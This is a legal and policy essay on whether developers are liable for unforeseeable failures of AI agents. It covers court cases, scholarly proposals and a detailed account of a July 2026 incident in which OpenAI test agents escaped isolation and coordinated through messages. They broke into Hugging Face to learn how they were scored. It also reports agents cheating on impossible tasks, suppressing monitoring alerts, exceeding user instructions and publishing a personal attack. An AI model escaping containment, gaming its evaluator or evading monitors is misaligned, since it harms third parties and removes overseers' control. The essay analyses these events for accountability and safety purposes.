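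Protection also depends on national law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into effect, and an injured person normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants would rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Outcomes may differ even among countries that meet the deadline, because the directive lets them keep existing exceptions to the development risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded that defence altogether under the previous directive.

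### California's AB 316 and the draft SAFE AI Act

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, the manufacturer of the hybrid could not argue that the car made its own decision and was therefore responsible for the deaths.

The excuse that an AI agent acted on its own was doubtful even without AB 316. An AI agent cannot own property or pay damages, and courts look for a person or company behind the software, as Solicitors Journal notes. Singapore's judges did this in the Quoine case when they considered what the programmer knew. AB 316 is still useful because it stops a defendant from arguing that the agent's decision was an independent act that broke the link between the company and the injury.

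But the law expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The manufacturer could drop the word "autonomously" and use largely the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen a car poisoning people to save fuel. Whether the argument worked would again depend on how broadly the court described the risk. California's courts tend to use a broad category when they decide duty, which favours plaintiffs, but a jury can still look closely at the particular facts when it decides breach and proximate cause.

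The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, might avoid more of this dispute. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An action can be unintended whether or not anyone foresaw it, so the rule could cover new mechanisms and perhaps new categories of harm. The Act's final wording would determine whether developers could still argue that a harm was too remote.

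### Tesla and the distracted driver

A developer can also argue that a person's error caused the harm. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver's error, not a design defect, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*.

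In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can still be liable when the driver bears the larger share of the fault. A car company can easily foresee that drivers will get distracted, and a system that takes over part of the driving may make distraction more likely. Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe raised the same problem.

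The case is only limited evidence about emergent failures, though. McGee's distraction was an ordinary cause of a crash, and Autopilot was only assisting a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. A developer whose agent works overnight without supervision will often have no human supervisor to blame.

Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the court should throw out the verdict because it would require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation challenges only the punitive award, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible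 and that the jury blamed mainly the driver.

Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court does neither, the states want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The Chamber's objection that a company need not go beyond the industry's standard features matters more for developers of AI agents. If the appeals court agrees, a developer could foresee a failure, know how to prevent it, and still escape liability because its competitors had left out the same safeguard.

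## Should developers answer for failures they did not foresee?

Legal scholars disagree about whether existing rules put the cost of an emergent failure on the right party. Some think an unforeseeable harm is nobody's fault, so victims will go uncompensated unless the law changes. Others think developers already foresee enough to be held liable, or would if they had a reason to look. The dispute is partly about fairness and partly about facts, such as whether the developer could have built a more predictable agent.

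### Harm with nobody at fault

Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer who later became a judge, made an early case for change in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He imagined an air traffic control system called Alef that combines many programs from different sources. If Alef caused an accident, every program might have worked as its author intended. Karnow doubted that a court could identify one programmer's work as the proximate cause, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination.

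Jack Balkin, in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), added that many people work on such systems, which makes it even harder to trace a harm to one person's choices. Calo worries that courts will face victims with no perpetrator. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whose argument Abungu summarises, go further and argue that since nobody can predict all the ways an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would be enough.

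A shut-off in Calo's hybrid, or a delay before Railway deleted a customer's storage, would have worked without anyone listing the ways an agent might go wrong. Karnow's case is harder to answer, because it may be unclear who in a system like Alef should add such a limit. Responsibility was almost as unclear in the PocketOS case, but Railway could still have delayed deletions requested by programs, as it did for those made on its website. Even when knowledge is so scattered that no company could foresee how a failure would happen, one of them may still have been careless.

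Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) looks at people who rely on AI systems, such as a doctor who uses a program to read scans. Suppose a doctor working alone misses five tumours in 100 and the program misses two. The program does better because it finds patterns the doctor can't see, so the doctor often can't tell which of its answers are wrong. It is then reasonable for the doctor to defer to the program, and the two patients whose tumours it misses have no negligence claim against the doctor. Selbst also points out that people have limited attention, so they may be unable to meet a rule that requires them to catch a machine's rare mistakes, which was the job of the operator of the Uber test car.

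The legal scholar Herbosch (2025) replies in *Liability for AI Agents* that medical negligence law has always held doctors liable for taking unreasonable risks, not for failing to save every patient. For a doctor using AI, whether the risk was unreasonable depends on how suitable the program was, how closely the doctor supervised it and how far the doctor relied on its reasoning. This is a good answer to the charge that AI breaks negligence law, but it doesn't help the two patients, whose kind of bad luck negligence law has never compensated.

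### Is a foreseeable category enough?

Herbosch thinks many of his colleagues exaggerate how unpredictable AI is because they assume a new technology must need new law. In his view, negligence requires only that the category of harm was foreseeable, and with current systems it nearly always is. For example, a developer can foresee that a program that reads scans may give a wrong diagnosis, or that a driverless car may crash.

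His reason is that current systems perform specific tasks, and he concedes that more autonomous agents might one day cause a category of harm that nobody could predict. That concession is relevant to a coding agent that can run any command, because it is not limited to one task. Even so, such agents have so far caused familiar harms, such as deleted data, break-ins and false messages. A developer could have listed most of them by asking what a careless or unscrupulous employee could do with the same access.

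Gabriel Weil also wants courts to take a broad view, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. But he does not think negligence law is enough, because a victim would still have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, and for some dangers nobody yet knows a precaution that works.

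One objection is that a broad enough category makes everything foreseeable. Anyone can foresee that AI agents will sometimes hurt people, so a requirement to foresee only that much would exclude no cases. Abungu's proposed category is nearly that broad. It covers any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction, and it is hard to think of an injury caused by an agent that falls outside it.

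One way to set a limit is to ask whether a careful developer would have known from the description what precautions to take. "An agent with permission to delete files may delete live data" suggests backups or a delay, and a jury can compare their cost with the likely loss. "An agent may hurt somebody" suggests only that the developer should not release it. Most of the failures in earlier sections fit a description that suggests specific precautions.

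A vague category is also a bigger problem for proximate cause than for duty. After a judge uses one to decide that the developer owed a duty, the jury must still decide whether the developer was careless, but no later test remains to limit liability once the jury has used one to decide proximate cause.

### Dividing the fault

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that general foreseeability can show that somebody owed a duty of care, but does not settle how to divide the fault between several parties. The developer, the deployer and the user could all have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions.

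Yao retells a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

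Yao would divide responsibility by having courts read the interaction log to find where the agent left the task the user had authorised. Heyneman, for example, had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to buy a sponsorship. Yao compares such an agent to an employee on a "frolic". Employers are normally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but not for harm they do while off on business of their own. If an agent drifts from its task without checking with the user, Yao would apply strict product liability. If the user directs every step, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply. If user and agent share the planning, Yao would adapt the rules for contractors and professional advisers.

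Yao also proposes a standard for developers, whose agents should check that a plan respects the user's limits, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps as they go and keep records that investigators can use.

The test works best for deciding the user's share of responsibility. It works less well when the instructions are loose, because the broader the permission, the harder it is to say when the agent exceeded it. In February 2026, according to Yao, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to respond to people and write blog posts, and had not reviewed this post.

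Finding where an agent departed from its task also doesn't identify who could have prevented the harm. The agent at PocketOS departed from its task when it sent the deletion command, but Railway could most easily have provided a safeguard, even though it had no part in the conversation between the user and the agent.

### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu would put more of the burden on developers because they chose to build systems they cannot predict. Abungu argues that engineers simplify problems by leaving out details. Someone designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, developers who train a huge neural network to score well leave out how it reaches its answers. They also choose to give it a goal and let it find the means. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability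 by arguing that a system was unpredictable when they made it that way.

In Abungu's main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly lowers the priority of a heart patient, who dies. The developer blames an "emergent interaction" between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and says nobody could have anticipated it. In a state such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, this defence could end the case before a jury heard it. Abungu proposes that the judge ask only whether the injury belongs to the broad category of harm from autonomous agents. The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care.

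Critics may say the change would discourage useful products. Abungu answers that it covers only personal injury and doesn't guarantee that any plaintiff will win. Because it covers only personal injury, it also wouldn't help a business like PocketOS.

It is harder to say whether developers could have chosen a less opaque design. Abungu names several, including decision trees and systems of written rules, but admits that they are usually less accurate or harder to scale up. They are good enough for some jobs. The pneumonia model that Lemley and Casey describe was simple enough for researchers to read, which is how they caught its error about asthma. But no one has a decision tree that can answer email and repair software. The realistic alternatives for developers of such agents were to give them less freedom or not build them.

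A readable design also does not guarantee predictable behaviour. The rules of the Game of Life fit in three sentences, but people still have to run a pattern to see what it does. Quoine and B2C2 used ordinary deterministic software, and the selling program in the flash crash followed a rule that anyone could understand. Those failures came from the data and from other programs, so opacity accounts for less of the problem than Abungu suggests. Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to such systems and replies that developers could still reduce it by thinking more broadly at the design stage. That is probably true, but a minimum price or a spending limit would reduce it without making the system any easier to read.

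The argument is much stronger for autonomy. A developer decides whether an agent can delete, pay or publish without asking, and can nearly always offer a version that asks first, though it is slower and more tiresome to use. On this view, giving an unpredictable system the power to do irreversible harm may be careless, even if building the system is not careless in itself.

Abungu also points out that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when a defendant's own conduct has made the facts hard to establish. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same time and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He could not show who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not. The comparison is imperfect because that court already knew both hunters had been careless, whereas carelessness is usually in dispute when the case involves an opaque agent.

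### The incentive not to look

A developer that suspects a test would reveal a dangerous failure has a reason not to run it if the repair would be expensive. If the test finds the failure, the developer must either pay for the repair or explain to a jury why it didn't. If the developer never runs the test, it can say that nobody knew about the failure. The law also considers what a developer should have known, but the victim then has to show what the missing test would have found.

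In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot predict how AI systems will behave, and that the companies that could find out have little incentive to do so. Rane would change the incentive by having courts and regulators start from assumptions that count against the developer.

Regulators would presume that people will wrongly credit AI systems with human-like understanding, and that companies need a push to test for dangers and share what they find. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. They would also presume that nobody should use AI for decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people. A company could rebut these presumptions in four ways:

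- publishing a detailed account of how its system behaves, including how it fails
- having independent testers try the system on a representative sample of real uses
- letting trusted outsiders check the data and code behind the tests
- submitting the system to a new review before anyone uses it for a different purpose.

Rane gives the example of a hiring tool that might have learned never to select student athletes, redheads or people from a certain postcode. Rane argues that because US law does not protect these groups, the seller has no duty to test for such biases and the applicants have no grounds to sue. The presumptions would give the seller a reason to test for them.

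Rane gets some facts wrong. The main AI companies do publish tests of how their models misbehave, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but they choose what to report, so independent testing would add more than another company report. Federal investigators had already traced the failure in the Tempe crash to rules that Uber's engineers wrote, but Rane treats the cause as unknown and suggests that the car's training data might have lacked examples of red-headed jaywalkers. The investigators' finding undermines the example but supports Rane's wider argument, because the public learned the cause after an outside agency examined the company's records.

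The incentives might not work as Rane expects, either. Rane thinks a driverless car company might publish its failures with pedestrians to reduce its responsibility for later accidents. But a pedestrian who steps into the road can't do much with a published failure rate, and in a negligence case the figure would help prove that the company foresaw the harm. So companies would need an explicit legal reward for disclosure. Rane suggests protection from liability as one option, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

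Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose looking for evidence of foresight in the AI system itself. They use its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for human foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They then map how each person and program contributed to the harm. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer sold a general tool, so each can blame the software.

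Their proposal would let courts infer what a company knew from records such as logs and training data. Logs of earlier runs could be strong evidence. If hundreds of them showed agents using passwords they had happened to find, the developer could hardly claim to be surprised by the next case. A log of the accident itself is weaker evidence, since it may show what the agent predicted at that moment but not what anyone knew before release. Training data are weaker still, because developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes warnings about almost every known danger. If courts treated a company as knowing all of it, nearly everything would be foreseeable again.

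### Paying without fault

Strict liability applies whether or not someone was careful. A person who keeps a tiger has to pay for a mauling however strong the cage was, even if nobody could have predicted when the tiger would escape.

The liability rule affects how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose each run of an agent earns its operator $1 and causes an average of $1.50 of harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the operator pays nothing because it took reasonable care, so it keeps going. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm, loses 50 cents a run and stops. But if each run is also worth $1 to other people, the total benefit exceeds the harm by 50 cents a run, so stopping loses that net benefit.

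Herbosch takes this second possibility seriously, because driverless cars could make roads safer even for people who never buy one. He favours strict liability for the developers of complex systems, with insurance schemes or public subsidies covering some of the cost. Weil would also make some developers strictly liable. Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt whoever caused it, so Weil would add punitive damages when an accident nearly became too large for any company or insurer to cover.

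Neither proposal fully avoids the dispute over foreseeability. Calo warns that even strict liability may require a foreseeable category of harm. The mink case he cites was decided instead on which risks make an activity unusually dangerous. Under either rule, the parties would still argue about how to describe the risk. Strict liability is most useful to a victim who suffered a familiar kind of harm and cannot prove that anyone was careless.

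Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" that would certify AI programs and charge their developers a premium based on risk. The registry would pay for any covered accident involving a certified program, regardless of fault or proximate cause.

The registry would still have to foresee how often accidents happen in order to set its premiums. Suppose it insures 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss. It expects 100 claims a year, or $5 million, so it can charge $500 an agent. If the failures are independent, there will usually be between about 80 and 120 claims a year. But if all 10,000 agents are copies of one model with one hidden flaw, there might be no claims for decades and then 10,000 in one night, totaling $500 million. The average yearly loss is the same, but a fund that holds a few years' premiums could not pay those claims. Waymo's cars all needed help in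 the same blackout, which shows that copies can fail together.

### Hindsight and the cost of caution

People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24% thought the risk was high enough to justify it. A second group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% judged the city negligent. A third group received an instruction designed to counteract hindsight, which made no significant difference.

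Hindsight bias is a serious problem for any proposal that lets a jury decide whether a developer took enough care, as Abungu's and Herbosch's do. Once jurors know that an agent found a password and erased a database, that sequence will look obvious to them. Evidence from before the accident can partly correct for this. Public reports of coding agents deleting databases go back to at least July 2025, so a jury would not need hindsight to find this kind of failure foreseeable in 2026. Strict liability is another remedy, because jurors would not have to judge the developer's care.

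Herbosch adds that developers cannot make AI systems perfect, because each further improvement takes much more data and time. Suppose a program makes 1,000 errors a year, each causing $1,000 of harm. Halving the errors costs $100,000 a year and prevents $500,000 of harm. Halving them again costs $200,000 and prevents $250,000. A third halving would cost $400,000 and prevent only $125,000, so a sensible developer stops after the second, with 250 errors left. A court would be requiring perfection if it held the developer careless for those remaining errors.

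Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for every error, but it would also stop after the second halving, because a third would cost $400,000 and avoid only $125,000 in damages. The developer, rather than the victims, would bear the remaining $250,000 of harm. That could push a useful product off the market if most of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it.

### What each party controls

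Developers can also point out that they don't choose where their agents work. The deployer decides which files an agent can read, which passwords it can find and whether a backup exists. Each party is well placed to foresee something different:

| Party | What it controls | What it can best foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, default settings and which actions need approval | How often the agent exceeds its instructions across all customers |
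| Deployer | Data, passwords, permissions and backups | What a mistake could destroy in its own systems |
| User | The instruction and sometimes the supervision | Whether a proposed action is the one they wanted |
| Outside service | Confirmations, delays and recovery | What each command will do |

Making one party pay for everything would weaken the others' reasons to be careful. Suppose a deployer could cut its expected loss from $10,000 a year to $1,000 by spending $200 on restricting an agent's password. If the developer covers every loss, the deployer gains nothing by doing this. If the deployer covers them all, the developer has less reason to spend $1 million on a safer default setting, even though that is only $100 for each of 10,000 customers.

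Herbosch would let blameless outsiders, such as a patient or a cyclist, claim against both the developer and the deployer. Between those two, the deployer's share of the responsibility would grow with its understanding of the agent's limits, which would give developers a reason to explain those limits.

The rule works only if the information is specific enough to act on. A deployer cannot act on a notice that an agent "may make mistakes". A deployer who is warned that the agent may lose early instructions in a long conversation would know to enforce a rule through permissions instead, which would have protected Summer Yue's email. A developer that knew about such a limit and issued only the general notice would have a weak case for making its customer bear the loss.

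## Was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face foreseeable?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and each description fits part of what happened.

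### The attack

OpenAI was running an internal test with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. But the agents could install software through an internal server that had its own internet connection, so the test was connected to real systems.

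Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the software server, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

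OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and blocked agents tend to look for another way to complete a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed online, and on 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, eventually on 41 of them. They copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face said they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later.

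The agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Many could already produce the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would reject answers reached by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents also wanted solutions to their tasks, the motive Hugging Face described. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify 100 of the attackers by main motive. These classifiers labeled about 60% as trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not check these labels in detail.

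They also spent only six days at OpenAI, worked through seven agreed questions, and used almost no data from before 7 July. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI investigated the incident. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but the main source on what OpenAI could have foreseen is OpenAI itself.

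### California's case

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He claims the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped, and that it tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

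Neither Xinhua nor Smalley reports how many of the 80 incidents happened before July, so the figure alone doesn't show that the attack was foreseeable. Incidents after the attack could not have warned anybody. Some earlier ones may have gone unnoticed until OpenAI searched millions of old records for misbehaviour after the attack, and those could have served as warnings only if somebody had looked sooner.

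The complaint also cites later events, including OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosure may help the state show a continuing danger, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI knew in July.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. It is not suing for negligence. Foreseeability mainly supports the first accusation, because a company that expected such an attack should not have assured people that its safeguards were strong. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities.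 If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalty would be $400,000, and the court orders would matter far more to OpenAI. The court could also count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) partly supports the reply, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing. But the reply is weak on foreseeability, because a lab should expect a problem that every lab has identified. It works better as an argument that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, much like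 the one the Chamber of Commerce makes for Tesla. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed their incidents only after the attack, so their disclosures cannot show what OpenAI should have known before it.

### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, later described what she had got wrong at the start of the inquiry. She knew from OpenAI's announcement that several models had been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, and she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several helpers. She had seen reports of agents leaving notes for each other, but thought they might be a garbled account of something ordinary, such as the summaries an agent writes for itself. She also assumed that the agents' goal was to get the answer keys.

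The cooperation also surprised Cotra. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Six months earlier, by her account, the typical public case of cheating was a single agent that edited its tests or opened an answer file.

Cotra's record of her wrong guesses is better evidence than most recollections, which are prone to hindsight bias. But her wrong guesses were all about the mechanism. She already knew what kind of event it was because she was guessing after the break-in. If someone who studies such risks still misjudged how the attack worked, outsiders had little chance of predicting the mechanism in advance.

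OpenAI's staff had information that Cotra lacked, and some of them already knew that agents were sending each other messages.

### What people knew by 7 July

OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, so that decision can be judged only on what people knew by then. The account of events below comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew at the time |
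|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible training task tried to break into the software server to reach the internet | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 13 May | An agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face credential that was exposed online | No sign that anyone noticed |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
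| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run used the software server to exchange messages and probe the network | Responders traced an alert to the run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software server | Responders found this and took the server offline |

The first two events resemble the July attack, which makes it easy to read too much into them. They took place among a huge number of training runs, and nobody appears to have picked them out. They do show that the records contained useful evidence that a search could have found. At that time, OpenAI monitored its agents' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and paid less attention to research tests.

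The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI established this by reviewing old records after the attack, so the finding is evidence that the company could have found out earlier, but not that anyone there knew.

The last three events are much harder for OpenAI to explain, because by 5 July various members of staff had seen agents get onto the internet, exchange messages and take over a company server, all without permission. The security team closed the route the agents had used to gain control, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the tests then resumed.

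OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That may well be why they allowed the restart, but it is a poor excuse because the relevant facts were all inside one company. In the PocketOS case, the facts were scattered among companies that had little reason to share information.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The hindsight qualification is fair for the events of early May. It is less convincing for 5 July, since it is foreseeable that agents which have just hacked one server during a hacking test may hack another.

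There were public warnings as well. In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during those months. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not yet have made one hard to shut down, but METR expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

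OpenAI took part in the assessment, so it almost certainly knew the conclusion. But the forecast does not closely match the attack. OpenAI launched the July agents itself and knew they were running, though not what they were doing. METR was also mainly concerned with whether agents could keep operating against a company's wishes, not whether they could break into another company. The published version may also have been milder than METR's private view. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls.

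The assessment came with METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which before the attack described 44 real cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour happens, because METR picked the most interesting ones from its own tests and otherwise relied on what companies disclosed. They did offer OpenAI a practical lesson about monitoring. No agent had managed to disable it or erase the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

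### Which warnings mattered

The attack was a case of agents in a security test breaking into systems outside the test. OpenAI's staff had direct warnings of this kind of failure in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and METR's work provided less direct support for those warnings. The category is also narrow enough to suggest precautions, such as cutting the test off from the internet or stopping it when an agent gets out. California is right that the attack was foreseeable at this level of detail.

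OpenAI could have foreseen parts of the mechanism, but not all of it. ImpossibleBench had shown in 2025 that agents often cheat on tasks with no honest solution, and OpenAI's own results contained 198 tasks that no model had solved. Some of those tasks may only be very hard, but an agent stuck on one has much the same reason to cheat. Staff also knew that agents could pass messages through the software server. No warning suggested that hundreds of agents with different tasks would work together for days to learn about a scorer. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents might have helped, but they came out four months too late. The flaw that let agents back onto the internet in July was also new.

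Nobody could have predicted the specific break-in that began at Hugging Face on 11 July. But Hugging Face was a more likely victim than most companies, because it hosts material related to security tests and agents had already used its customers' credentials in May. Someone who had read the May records closely might have put it on a short list of likely victims.

### Would precautions against the category have been enough?

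A precaution aimed at the wrong mechanism could easily have failed. If OpenAI had expected agents to try to steal answer keys, as Cotra first assumed, moving the keys out of reach would have done little good. The agents could work out the answers without them and were mostly after something else.

Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have helped more, since most of the agents' discussions were about them. But a developer needs some tasks that no current model can solve in order to measure the next model. A few agents with other tasks might also have looked for a way out.

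Cutting every connection between the test and the internet would have stopped the attack, regardless of the agents' goals or how they cooperated. OpenAI would have had to load the necessary software in advance, and some tasks might not have worked. The company has since removed the software server from these test environments and barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly.

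However, OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents, so it had foreseen the danger well enough to take a precaution, but the precaution was too weak. Unlike the forgetful driver in Calo's garage example, who would not look for a way to defeat an automatic shut-off, an agent in a hacking test has the skill to find a flaw in its barriers and sometimes a reason to try. Running more agents also makes an escape more likely. If 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If they can also exchange messages, one agent's success lets the others out too.

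Foreseeing the category was therefore enough to choose the right kind of precaution. To judge how strong the precaution had to be, OpenAI also needed to know something about the mechanism, in particular that its agents shared what they found. Some of its staff had known about the sharing since late May.

Developers could not rely on the agents' own judgment in place of a barrier. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wrote in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most of those agents continued anyway. One refused to take part. Very few considered alerting a human, and none tried.

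A simple stopping rule would have depended less on any barrier holding. OpenAI could have decided in advance to end a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, and to restart it only after someone had worked out how and why. Writing that rule requires foreseeing only the category of failure. The rule would have applied in late May, and a version that also covered attacks on OpenAI's own servers would have applied on 5 July. Such a rule would not have made the models safer, and it would have delayed research whenever an alarm turned out to be harmless.

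OpenAI has now adopted something similar. When its monitoring raises one of the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack. But the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June did not need better monitoring to stop the run, because they had found the agents' messages two weeks before the break-in.
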